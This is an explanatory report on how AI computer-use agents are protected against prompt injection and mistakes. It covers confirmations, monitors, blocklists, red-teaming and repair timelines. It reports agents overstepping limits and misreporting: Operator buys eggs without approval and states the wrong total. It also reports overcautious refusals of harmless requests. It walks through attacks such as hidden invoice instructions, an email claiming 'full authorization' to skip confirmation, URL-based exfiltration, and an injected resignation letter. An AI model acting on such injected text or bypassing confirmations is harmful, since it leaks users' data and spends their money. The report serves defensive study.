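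Suppose an invoice arrives with an instruction in pale grey text to change the supplier's bank account number. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist such instructions, and its classifiers scan the screenshot. Anthropic says that if the classifiers flag the text, they now steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from its user. If both defences fail and Claude tries to change the number, the accounting program blocks the change because the agent's login lacks permission. If the programmer had given the agent the bookkeeper's login, the attack could have succeeded.

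A misread total is harder for Anthropic to notice. If Claude types 12,500 instead of 1,250, a classifier has no attack to detect and the exchange looks normal. Anthropic advises against using Claude without human oversight for work that requires perfect precision, and entering invoice totals fits that description.

| What goes wrong | What Anthropic supplies | What the wholesaler must supply | Who finds out |
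|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters the wrong total | The model and a warning about its limits | A comparison with the original invoice; approval of drafts | The wholesaler, if it checks; Anthropic, if the wholesaler reports the error |
| An invoice contains hidden instructions | Training against prompt injection; a scan of screenshots | A login with few permissions; someone to answer Claude's question | Whoever reads Claude's reply |
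| The accounting program freezes halfway through an entry | A model that can change its plan after an error message | Code that reports the error and stops the remaining actions; a way to clear the half-finished entry | The wholesaler |
| An employee uses the agent to forge invoices | Classifiers for misuse; the power to restrict access | Separate logins and a log of each person's actions | Anthropic, if a classifier catches it; the wholesaler, if its log reveals it or Anthropic acts |

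The scan of screenshots is less useful to a company like this one, which may well want to run invoice entry overnight, when nobody is there to answer Claude's question. Anthropic offers to turn off the classifiers for uses without a person involved, but in those uses nobody would notice a successful attack until later.

If the wholesaler used OpenAI's model instead, it would face similar decisions. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a 2026 version of its guide for developers, recommends that an agent ask the user immediately before confirming a financial transaction or deleting data, and that the user take over for the final step of changing a password. The guide counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it to someone, so the agent needs approval before it types a bank account number. The wholesaler could give that approval in its original instructions if it specified exactly how the agent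 may use the data.

OpenAI also expects developers to do some of what it does for its own products. Its *Safety best practices* recommends that they test their applications against attacks, have people review the output where possible, and give users a way to report problems, with a person monitoring the reports. If an invoice goes missing, the supplier will complain to the wholesaler, and the complaint will reach the company that developed the model only if the wholesaler passes it on.

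The chain is longer if a software firm sells the invoice agent to many businesses. Until recently, misuse by one of those businesses could lead Anthropic to restrict the whole firm. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let such a firm identify the customer behind each request so a restriction can apply to that customer alone. A beta feature can notify the firm when Anthropic imposes or lifts a restriction.

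OpenAI has a similar system of safety identifiers. According to its *Safety checks*, OpenAI can block an individual user, currently for suspicious work in biology or chemistry, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. These systems deal with customers who break the rules, and would not alert anyone to a mistyped total.

### What the model's developer can see

Anthropic receives every screenshot that the wholesaler sends to Claude. It doesn't receive the rest of the accounting database, and it can't watch the bookkeeper approve a draft on the wholesaler's own system, so it may see Claude click Save without learning whether the entry was correct.

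Anthropic also has limited rights to use the data it does see. According to its *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*, it doesn't train its models on business customers' data unless they report material to it or opt in. By default, it keeps screenshots for up to 30 days to help enforce its rules, then deletes them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows longer periods for some data: up to two years for content that classifiers flag as a violation, up to seven years for the classifiers' scores, and five years for data customers submit as feedback.

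Anthropic's documents are not entirely consistent about default data retention. *API and data retention* indicates that the company does not retain prompts and replies by default, except for a group of models that require 30 days' retention. This group includes the Fable and Mythos models, which are among the most capable Anthropic offers.

Some customers also have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store prompts or replies after replying. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged sessions. The Fable and Mythos models are not available under such an agreement without special authorisation, so Anthropic can better investigate misuse of the models that could do the most harm. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays with Amazon.

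These terms are good for the wholesaler, which doesn't want to share its suppliers' prices. But they weaken the argument that a company learns about an agent's failures simply by releasing it. If Claude enters a wrong total and nobody reports it, Anthropic has no reason to look at that session and normally isn't allowed to train on it.

Developers who use OpenAI's agent also send OpenAI screenshots or page text, and OpenAI warns that turning off storage in a request does not stop all data retention.

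### What developers report and what consumers reveal

Developers often run the same task many times, so they can provide unusually precise feedback, such as a completion rate, which few consumers could report. When Anthropic released its updated tool in 2026, it published results from a customer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems that lack APIs. The customer's longest claims task fell from 32 minutes to 13, the cost per task fell by about 30%, and the agents completed all the tasks. Anthropic chose this customer for an announcement, so the results are probably better than usual.

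Other developers report problems with the safeguards when connecting the model to their own software. In the forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer running OpenAI's preview model directly on Windows, without the recommended isolation, asked how to make it ignore a safety warning and carry on. In *How to Acknowledge "Confirming action with user" When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, another developer wanted to give the model the confirmation it seemed to be waiting for, but could not work out how because the API had supplied no warning to acknowledge.

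Consumers use an agent for a wider range of tasks and usually don't know how it works. In its own desktop app, Anthropic asks users for permission before Claude opens each application, so the company can redesign the question if people misunderstand it. When a bookkeeper misunderstands a confirmation in a wholesaler's software, the wholesaler has to notice the problem and fix it. A developer beta is therefore a good test of whether an agent can finish the same form a thousand times, but it reveals little about whether ordinary users know what they are approving.

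A beta can also leave out important work. OpenAI advises against using preview models for business-critical work unless the customer can switch models at short notice. This is reasonable advice, but companies that follow it will mostly test the agent on jobs where failure doesn't matter much.

Not every improvement during a beta comes from feedback. In its first documentation, Anthropic asked developers to comment on the model's responses, the API and the documentation itself, and warned that scrolling was unreliable. It later added a dedicated scrolling action. Developers may have helped with the design, but Anthropic knew about the problem before the beta began.

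### When Anthropic's tool left beta

Accounts of when Anthropic's tool left beta conflict, perhaps because the company uses the name "computer use" for several products. One was a separate research preview on Macs, offered to Pro and Max subscribers through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) confirm that the API tool left beta on August 19, 2026, almost 22 months after its release. Developers can use the new version, `computer_toolset_20260801`, without adding a beta label to their requests.

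The new version reached Google Cloud the next day. Customers on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry still have only earlier versions, which remain in beta. So a company could be using a finished product or an experimental one, depending on where it buys access to Claude.

In October 2026, Anthropic began a beta of ready-made code that runs the loop between Claude and the customer's computer. Developers no longer have to write that code, but they still supply the computer and the function that asks a person for approval. Anthropic's four main precautions are almost word for word the same as in October 2024.

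## Which safeguards protect users of a preview, and how well do they work?

The Operator preview that subscribers tried in January 2025 had built-in safeguards, whereas OpenAI's API customers later had to build their own. OpenAI published test results for most of Operator's safeguards. It arranged them in layers, so that if one failed to stop a harmful action, another might.

Some of these layers are behaviours that OpenAI trained into the model. Others run outside the model and take effect regardless of what the model does. These outside layers matter most when an attacker has manipulated the model, because it may then also fail to refuse or to ask permission.

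| Safeguard | What triggers it | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A harmful request, or one that OpenAI considers too risky | Operator declines | The model's training |
| Blocked sites | An attempt to open a site on OpenAI's list | Operator can't open it | Software outside the model |
| Takeover | A page that needs a password or payment details | The user takes control of the browser, and Operator takes no screenshots meanwhile | The model's training to hand over; software that stops the screenshots |
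| Confirmation | An action with outside effects, such as sending an email | Operator asks the user to approve it | The model's training |
| Watch mode | The user leaves or becomes inactive while Operator is on a sensitive site | Operator pauses until the user returns | Software outside the model |
| Prompt-injection monitor | Suspicious content on the screen | Operator pauses and the user sees a warning | A separate model |

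### Refusals and blocked sites

OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful requests and also some legitimate ones where a mistake could be serious. For example, Operator was supposed to decline to make bank transfers. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) gives deciding on a job application as another example.

OpenAI tested whether Operator would refuse harmful requests by writing scenarios in which the request came either at the start of a conversation or partway through. Operator refused 97% of the illicit activities, 97% of the prohibited financial activities, such as buying regulated goods, and every search for sensitive personal data. It also refused 94% of the tasks in a separate, synthetic set of legitimate but high-risk tasks. OpenAI did not publish the size of either set, so these percentages could be based on a few dozen tasks or several thousand.

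A model can score well on such tests by refusing too much. Operator refused 45% of the harmless requests in OpenAI's standard test for ChatGPT, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. Those requests were probably chosen to look suspicious, so people ordering groceries would have met far fewer refusals.

Refusals are weakest against people who deliberately try to get around them. StrongREJECT is an academic test that wraps harmful requests in known jailbreaks. OpenAI tested Operator against the most effective tenth of these jailbreaks for each request. Operator scored 0.66 out of 1, better than GPT-4o's 0.37, but a determined user could still often get past its refusals.

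The blocklist covered many gambling sites, adult sites, and drug and gun retailers, according to OpenAI. Because blocking a site doesn't depend on the model's judgment, the list should have worked even if a user had talked the model into visiting one. OpenAI could only block sites it knew about, and a drug dealer can open a new shop under a new address. OpenAI published no test of the list's coverage. The list also did little against prompt injection, because an attacker can put instructions in an email or a product review, on sites such as Gmail that OpenAI couldn't reasonably block.

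Automated checks also reviewed conversations as they happened and could issue a warning or block a prohibited activity. Human reviewers looked for abuse afterwards, especially deception and threats to children's safety.

### Confirmations

Refusals don't protect users when the model makes a mistake on a harmless request. Of the 13 errors in OpenAI's trial of 100 everyday tasks, 5 were hard to reverse or possibly severe. Besides the misdirected email and the misdated medication reminder, the model twice removed labels from emails in bulk and once ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

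OpenAI relied mainly on confirmations to reduce this risk, and estimated that they cut it by about 90%. It tested Operator on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for approval in 92% of the cases that required it (its recall). If every task counted equally, it failed to ask on about 49 tasks.

A confirmation prevents a mistake only if Operator asks and the user then notices what is wrong. If Operator asks with probability $r$ and the user notices with probability $c$, then

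$$\text{share of mistakes prevented} = r \times c$$

With $r = 0.92$, users would have to notice about 98% of the mistakes they were shown for confirmations to prevent 90% of all mistakes. If they noticed half, confirmations would prevent 46%. OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at its estimate, but it seems to have assumed that users are very attentive.

Some mistakes are also much easier to notice than others. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator selects all the emails under a Gmail label and prompts the user to confirm before deleting them. The user can check the label's name at a glance, but probably won't scroll through the emails to see whether any are worth keeping.

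Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its users would soon approve everything without reading it. OpenAI published no figure for how often Operator asked when it didn't need to.

About two weeks after the launch, Operator failed to ask a user for confirmation before making a purchase. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app showed that he had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including a tip and a priority delivery fee. Operator reported the total as $19.68.

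Operator should have asked before placing the order. Takeover might have given Fowler another chance to stop it, but Operator didn't need to hand him the browser to enter a card number because he had already logged in to the delivery services, where his credit cards were saved. Watch mode didn't stop Operator when he left, either. OpenAI's examples of sites that required supervision were email and financial services, not grocery shops.

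OpenAI told Fowler that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and that it had begun tightening the requirements. OpenAI's own test had already found that Operator asked for confirmation, on average, 92% of the time when it should have. If that rate applied to purchases, a user who placed ten orders would have had a 57% chance of at least one going through without approval.

By September 2026, OpenAI had a more informative test, which measured harmful outcomes instead of counting the agent's questions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic email, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the agent when to stop and ask.

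| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to cause trouble, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Comparing each model with and without the policy is more useful. The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal with purchases and less with leaks, probably because a purchase has an obvious moment to stop and ask, while an agent can leak private data just by typing it into a form. The policy helped GPT-6 Astra much less because its training had already removed most of the failures. Neither this test nor the one on 607 tasks measured how carefully real people read the questions before giving approval.

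### Watch mode

On sensitive sites, watch mode paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or moved to another page, and let it continue when they came back. OpenAI's main example was email, where Operator might accidentally share something private. Watch mode doesn't rely on the model to recognise a risky action.

The software could detect that a user had left, but someone can keep the page open while thinking about something else. Even an attentive user may not react in time if the agent clicks Send a moment after opening the wrong draft. OpenAI did not report how many mistakes users caught while watching, so nobody outside the company can tell how much this safeguard helped.

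People give an agent a job so that they can do something else, but watch mode made them supervise it. OpenAI's later cloud browser dropped this requirement, so tasks can continue after the user leaves.

### The model's resistance to injected instructions

Confirmations and watch mode also hindered prompt injection, but OpenAI first tried to make the model ignore instructions from anyone except its user. It tested this on the 31 scenarios used for Operator's launch score. With no protection, the model was susceptible in 62% of cases. Warnings in its standing instructions reduced this to 47%, and the final model, which had further protections, was susceptible in 23%.

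OpenAI probably ran each of the 31 scenarios more than once and averaged the results, because no whole number of scenarios out of 31 rounds to 47% or 62%. The test was still small. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of all attacks, a result of 23% would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 40%. In fact, the test used attacks that had worked on older versions, which makes improvement easier to see but doesn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

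OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning. This is fair, because an agent that obeys an instruction to scroll down has technically failed but harmed no one. The monitor caught the concerning case, and watch mode would have covered it too.

### The prompt-injection monitor

The monitor was a separate model that checked Operator's screen for prompt injections. If it detected a possible injection, it paused the task and showed the user a warning. OpenAI tuned it to miss as few injections as possible, which meant more false alarms.

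On 77 injection attempts taken from red-teaming sessions, the monitor had 99% recall and 90% precision. It missed one borderline attempt, which did not succeed against Operator. OpenAI had raised recall from 79% in one day after one such session, so the 99% figure applies to attacks much like those its testers had recently found. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 benign screens from normal use.

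The monitor's false-alarm rate is therefore 46 out of 13,704, or about 0.34% per screen. This sounds tiny, but an agent sees many screens while doing a job. If each screen has the same independent chance of setting off the monitor, the chance of at least one needless halt in a task of 50 screens is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{46}{13{,}704}\right)^{50} \approx 0.15$$

About one such task in seven would stop because of a false alarm. However, successive screenshots often show the same page, so false alarms probably come in clusters. Fewer tasks would then stop, but some would stop repeatedly.

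OpenAI's monitor had 90% precision on a test set where attacks were common, meaning that 90% of its alarms were correct. Attacks are presumably much rarer in real use, which would make a larger share of its alarms false.

Suppose that one screen in 100,000 contains an attack. Among 100,000 screens, the monitor will almost certainly catch the one attack, but it will also flag about 336 harmless screens. Only about 0.3% of its alarms will be real. In general, if $b$ is the share of screens that contain an attack, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

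$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Given the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, 90% of its alarms would be real only if about one screen in 34 contained an attack, a rate that would make the web unusable. If one screen in 1,000 contained an attack, about 23% of alarms would be real. OpenAI has not published what share of Operator's screens contain attacks, and the share surely varies between someone who only orders groceries and someone who reads email from strangers.

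OpenAI's figures show the same gap. To catch 76 attacks with 90% precision, the monitor must have raised about 8 false alarms on the test set. Using the 46 false alarms from normal use instead would give a precision of 62%. Even 62% would greatly overstate the monitor's precision in real use, because 77 attacks among fewer than 14,000 screens is a very high rate.

Recall doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so the monitor would still catch nearly every attack resembling those in the test. But the frequency of attacks is likely to affect how users respond to warnings. Someone who runs one 50-screen task a day would see a needless halt about once a week and, at one attack per 100,000 screens, a real attack about once every five and a half years. By then, they would have good reason to assume that the warning about the real attack was false.

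An attack can also get past a monitor by looking like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but one of its action items is to collect an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees, the attack worked half the time.

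OpenAI concluded that filters which sort incoming text into safe and malicious usually miss attacks as fully developed as this email. Spotting such an attack is like detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. The email targeted ChatGPT's research tool, not Operator, but the same difficulty applies to a monitor that checks only the screen.

The email also told the assistant that it had "full authorization" to process employee records. This claim targets confirmations, because a model that treats an action as already approved would not need to ask the user. The same well-written message can fool the model, stop it from asking for confirmation and look harmless to the monitor, so the failure rates of these layers should not be multiplied. Multiplying the model's 23% failure rate by the monitor's one miss in 77 gives about 0.3%, but that figure assumes the failures are independent.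 OpenAI acknowledged that many of Operator's layers relied on machine-learning models, which attackers can still fool.

### What changed with o3 Operator

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a newer model trained to reason before it answers. The company left the monitor unchanged and called it the primary defence against prompt injection. Developers using the API kept the older model.

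When OpenAI (2025) reran several of its earlier tests, the new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the required cases, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction in the set. The improvement on transactions was probably the one users most needed, since the agent had previously bought eggs without a user's approval. OpenAI had promised stricter confirmations for transactions, but the stronger model may also have contributed to the better result.

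The model now refused every harmful task in all three categories, while its rate of unnecessary refusals fell from 30% to 13%. A company can easily improve one of these numbers by making the other worse, so improving both is good evidence that the model has better judgement and isn't just more cautious.

Susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%, but on 31 scenarios this amounts to about one fewer failure, which could easily be chance. The jailbreak comparison needs even more caution because OpenAI's reported scores conflict. In May, it gave the original Operator a StrongREJECT score of 0.37 and its successor 0.97, but in January it had reported 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for GPT-4o. The May table may have used GPT-4o's score by mistake, in which case the improvement is smaller than it looks.

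### ChatGPT agent reached more people

ChatGPT agent followed two months later and was open to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro. It could browse pages as text, run commands in a terminal and read from connected apps such as Google Drive, so a successful attack could reach more of a user's data than it could in Operator.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new agent with both versions of Operator. The first three rows below cover attacks in the visual browser, based on scenarios that OpenAI's red teamers had found.

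| Test (higher is better) | Original Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asked for confirmation when required | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

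ChatGPT agent was better than o3 Operator at ignoring stray instructions, failing in 5% of cases compared with 11%. But it did worse on active data exfiltration, in which the agent has to find private information before sending it to the attacker. In OpenAI's test, these attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 25% for o3 Operator. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner, and a malicious comment on a website tells it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it elsewhere.

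The decline is concerning because connected apps gave the new agent more private information to find. It may be partly due to chance, but this is hard to judge because OpenAI didn't publish the number of scenarios. A gap of eight points could easily arise by chance with 100 scenarios per model, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

The drop in refusals of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, is harder to dismiss. The failure rate rose from 2% to 11%, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance even with 100 tasks. Confirmation requests may have limited the damage. In a separate test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, so an agent that wrongly agreed to transfer money would probably still have asked first. This protects a user who made the request by mistake, but does much less to stop one who wants to go ahead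 with something OpenAI meant to prevent.

OpenAI said its overall confirmation rate of 91.0% was an underestimate because the test counted many correct responses as failures. For the most important actions, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100% of permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It also passed eight manual tests in which it might have shared sensitive data by mistake. That is some evidence against obvious failures, but an agent that leaked data in one out of ten such tasks would still pass all eight tests 43% of the time.

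Asking users before acting protects them only if the agent waits for an answer. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, notes that the agent could sometimes proceed when a user did not respond to a request for feedback. The entry doesn't make clear whether this included purchases and other consequential actions, which OpenAI said required approval.

The results don't show that each release was safer than the last. ChatGPT agent was the most resistant of the three to ordinary injected instructions, but not to every kind of data theft. It also went to far more people, so the same failure rate would produce more failures.

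OpenAI pointed out that the attack tests measured the model without the product's other protections, which makes the 33% failure rate less alarming. But users care about how often an attack gets past all the protections, and OpenAI did not publish that rate for Operator or ChatGPT agent.

### Limits on what the agent could reach

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to resist prompt injection and also limited what a successful attacker could obtain. ChatGPT normally remembers details from earlier conversations, but OpenAI disabled this memory for the agent at launch, so an attacker who fooled the agent couldn't extract the user's details from it.

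A program running in the terminal could send files to an attacker's server within moments, without the user seeing a form or a Send button. OpenAI therefore restricted the terminal's network access to GET requests, which retrieve data from a server, and allowed them only for images, certain datasets such as official government statistics, and associated information.

A GET request can still leak data, because the agent can put a secret in the URL it requests. The attacker can then read the secret in the server's log, even if the server returns an ordinary picture. Restricting request types helps, but OpenAI also needed its monitors and its limits on what the terminal could download.

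OpenAI later built a safeguard against this trick for ChatGPT more generally. Called Safe Url, it checks whether an address would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval or blocks the request. OpenAI says Safe Url protects only against quiet leaks through the address itself. The page may still contain false information or harmful instructions.

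Watch mode also became stricter in ChatGPT agent. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email account, the user had to supervise it for the rest of the task. Checking only individual sites would have left a gap, because private details from the email remain in the agent's history and a malicious page can try to extract them even if the page itself looks unimportant. The blocklist covered both the browser and connected apps, so the agent couldn't use an app to reach a source blocked in the browser.

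Each of these limits covered only part of the problem. Disabling memory did not protect a document in Google Drive, and restricting the terminal did not stop the agent from typing a bank balance into a web form. But within its area, a limit can work even when the model has been completely fooled, which training can't guarantee. OpenAI later compared an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps the refunds they can issue because it expects some customers to lie successfully.

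Training has improved since then. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 selected injections on OpenAI's models in 2026. Attackers given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sent Dots 16,600 simulated attack emails mixed in with ordinary ones and recorded no successful attacks.

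Human testers still found weaknesses in Dots. Their attacks usually took a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several applications. They were also often hard to repeat. OpenAI updated the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It then launched the agents while continuing to work on known vulnerabilities. An 8.5% attack success rate is a big improvement on 27%, but still too high to give an agent unrestricted access to a bank account.

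Such limits make an agent less useful, so OpenAI had a reason to treat many of them as temporary. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it said it might revisit the restrictions on memory, the terminal and unsupervised work. It again began with tight limits when it replaced the agent's browser with a cloud browser. According to the launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the new browser worked only on public pages and could not sign in to a website or complete a payment. An attacker who hijacked it could not use it to get into the user's accounts, because it wasn't logged in to any.

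OpenAI has since allowed users to sign in. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that another model first checks the login request for signs of phishing, and users then type their passwords into a secure form that the agent's model can't see. This keeps an attacker from using the agent to steal a password. But the browser stays logged in for later tasks until the session expires, so a hijacked agent could use the account without knowing the password.

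## How does a newly found attack become a safeguard?

Most safeguards around a hosted agent rely on models the developer trained or tuned on known attacks. How well the safeguards work therefore depends on who finds new attacks and how fast the developer responds.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe a similar process. After someone finds an attack, the developer checks that it works repeatedly and turns it into a test, then updates a monitor or blocks the action that would do the damage. Later, the developer uses the attack to train the next model.

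### From a single success to a repair

An attack that works once may fail the next time, because an agent can respond differently to the same page. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public competition. Many failed against the model they had originally beaten, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

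To tell whether a repair has stopped an attack, a developer has to know how often the attack worked before the repair. If it succeeded half the time, five failures in a row after the repair are fairly good evidence, because luck alone would produce them only about 3% of the time. If it succeeded one time in ten, the developer needs 33 failures in a row to be equally confident.

To turn the attack into a test, the developer specifies the user's request, the page that contains the attack and the action that counts as a success. A program can then check the result without human supervision. Operator's launch score came from 31 scenarios of this kind, so OpenAI could rerun them all on each new version of the model.

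The fastest published repair is the update to Operator's prompt-injection monitor. After a red-teaming session found new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in one day. If both figures refer to OpenAI's set of 77 attempts, the monitor went from missing about 16 attacks to missing one. This was quick partly because the monitor is separate from the agent, so changing it doesn't alter how Operator shops or writes email. OpenAI did not report whether the update caused more false alarms.

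Blocking a harmful action can be a more durable safeguard than improving a monitor. In OpenAI's analysis, an attack needs both a way to influence the agent and a harmful action the agent can take. A monitor is meant to detect the influence, while Safe Url, the check that stops ChatGPT from leaking a conversation through a web address, targets the harmful action, so it can work against an attack that nobody has seen before. OpenAI applied the same check to the pages and bookmarks that its Atlas browser agent opened.

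Retraining the agent usually takes longest. The developer has to train a new version and check that it can still do its ordinary work, since an agent that learned to ignore every instruction on a page would also ignore instructions for filling in a form.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automated much of this process. The company built an attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model makes similar ones more often.

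The attacker model writes a candidate attack and sends it to a simulator, which works out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses this record to revise the attack, and can repeat the process several times before submitting a final version. The record is much more useful than a simple report of failure because it may show that the agent almost complied, or the step at which it became suspicious.

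OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to train its attacker models because serious attacks can take tens or hundreds of steps, and it may not be clear until the end whether one has worked. The company also has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's full reasoning. Its attackers should improve as the models they are built from improve.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The attack made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive on the user's behalf instead, and it never wrote the reply.

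OpenAI then used this attack to strengthen Atlas. Its adversarial training exposes new versions of the agent to attacks that currently succeed, so the agent learns to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. By the time OpenAI published its account on December 22, 2025, it had released a newly trained version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also used the records of successful attacks to improve the monitors, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards.

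The account is good evidence that the process works from end to end, but it doesn't include how long the repair took. It also gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the update stopped nearly all of the new attacks or only a modest share of them.

### Anthropic's library of attacks

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company keeps a growing library of attacks found by its own automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real-world use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library. It then uses the library to train future models and to improve the safeguards that are already running, which can be done sooner.

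During training, Anthropic shows Claude simulated web pages containing injections and rewards it for recognising and refusing them. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. A month later, OpenAI said its automated attacker had found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. Both can be true, since an automated system may find attacks that people miss and still be less inventive overall, but neither company published a comparison.

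An attack library also needs new attacks to remain useful. Anthropic retired the test it had developed for the Claude for Chrome pilot after none of the test's attacks succeeded against the company's newer models, and switched to stronger attacks from professional red teamers. This was sensible because a test that every model passes doesn't reveal any weaknesses for the developer to fix.

### What outside researchers found

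Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, paid $200 for a month's subscription to try Operator. In *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes getting the agent to copy private details, such as a home address and phone number, from accounts where the user was logged in and pass them to a page he controlled.

Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published them. His demonstrations kept working for roughly two weeks and then stopped. OpenAI didn't say what it had changed, so it may have fixed the general weakness or only blocked something specific to his demonstrations.

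Rehberger also noticed that some of his attempts set off Operator's monitor. When he tried again a few days later, the attacks often worked, partly because he had refined them. OpenAI had apparently not yet updated the monitor based on the attempts it caught. The company could do so in a day when red teamers handed over their findings, but an alarm during ordinary use did not by itself lead to such a quick update.

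The second case involves Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Before launch, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack it. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Perplexity later published an account of how it had addressed the findings.

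In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found a serious flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that could take over a user's Perplexity account when the user only asked for a summary of a web page. Brave reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. By August 13 the flaw seemed to be fixed. Brave published its report a week later, then found in further testing that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack.

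PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." Two months after the August fix, Brave found new ways to attack Comet through screenshots. Brave was developing its own browser agent, so it had a commercial interest in finding faults in a rival's. Even so, its timeline illustrates a common difficulty in that a developer can stop a reported attack and leave closely related ones working.

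Brave also recommended broader changes. It said a browser should separate the user's instructions from the page's content, check each proposed action against the user's request, require approval for sensitive actions, and keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI implemented several of these recommendations in Atlas. If so, a report about one company's product led to improvements in another company's product.

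The published cases give some idea of how long different repairs take.

| Repair | Who found the problem | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Update to Operator's monitor | OpenAI's red teamers | One day |
| Undisclosed change to Operator | Rehberger | About two weeks from his report |
| Changes to Comet | Brave | Two days for an incomplete fix; 19 days until the attack seemed to stop; later tests found it still incomplete |
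| Improved safeguards for Claude for Chrome | Anthropic's red team and other testing | About three months from the start of the pilot |
| Retrained Atlas agent | OpenAI's automated attacker | Not published |

These times aren't directly comparable. OpenAI took one day to improve a score on attacks it already had, whereas the time for Comet includes outside retesting, which is a harder standard.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme that pays outsiders for reports of safety problems, including hijacked agents. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear steps for fixing them. An attack must work at least half the time to qualify.

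The threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce, but it excludes some real dangers. An attack that works one time in ten would still harm about a thousand people if ten thousand agents encountered it. Early in his research, Rehberger once got Operator to change his GitHub status without asking for confirmation, but he could never repeat it. That result would not have qualified under the 2026 rule. An ordinary user who sees something odd happen once would be even less likely to meet the standard.

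### Did preview users make the difference?

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would use feedback from Operator's first users to make the agent safer. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity have not published any account of an ordinary user's report leading to a specific safeguard against prompt injection.

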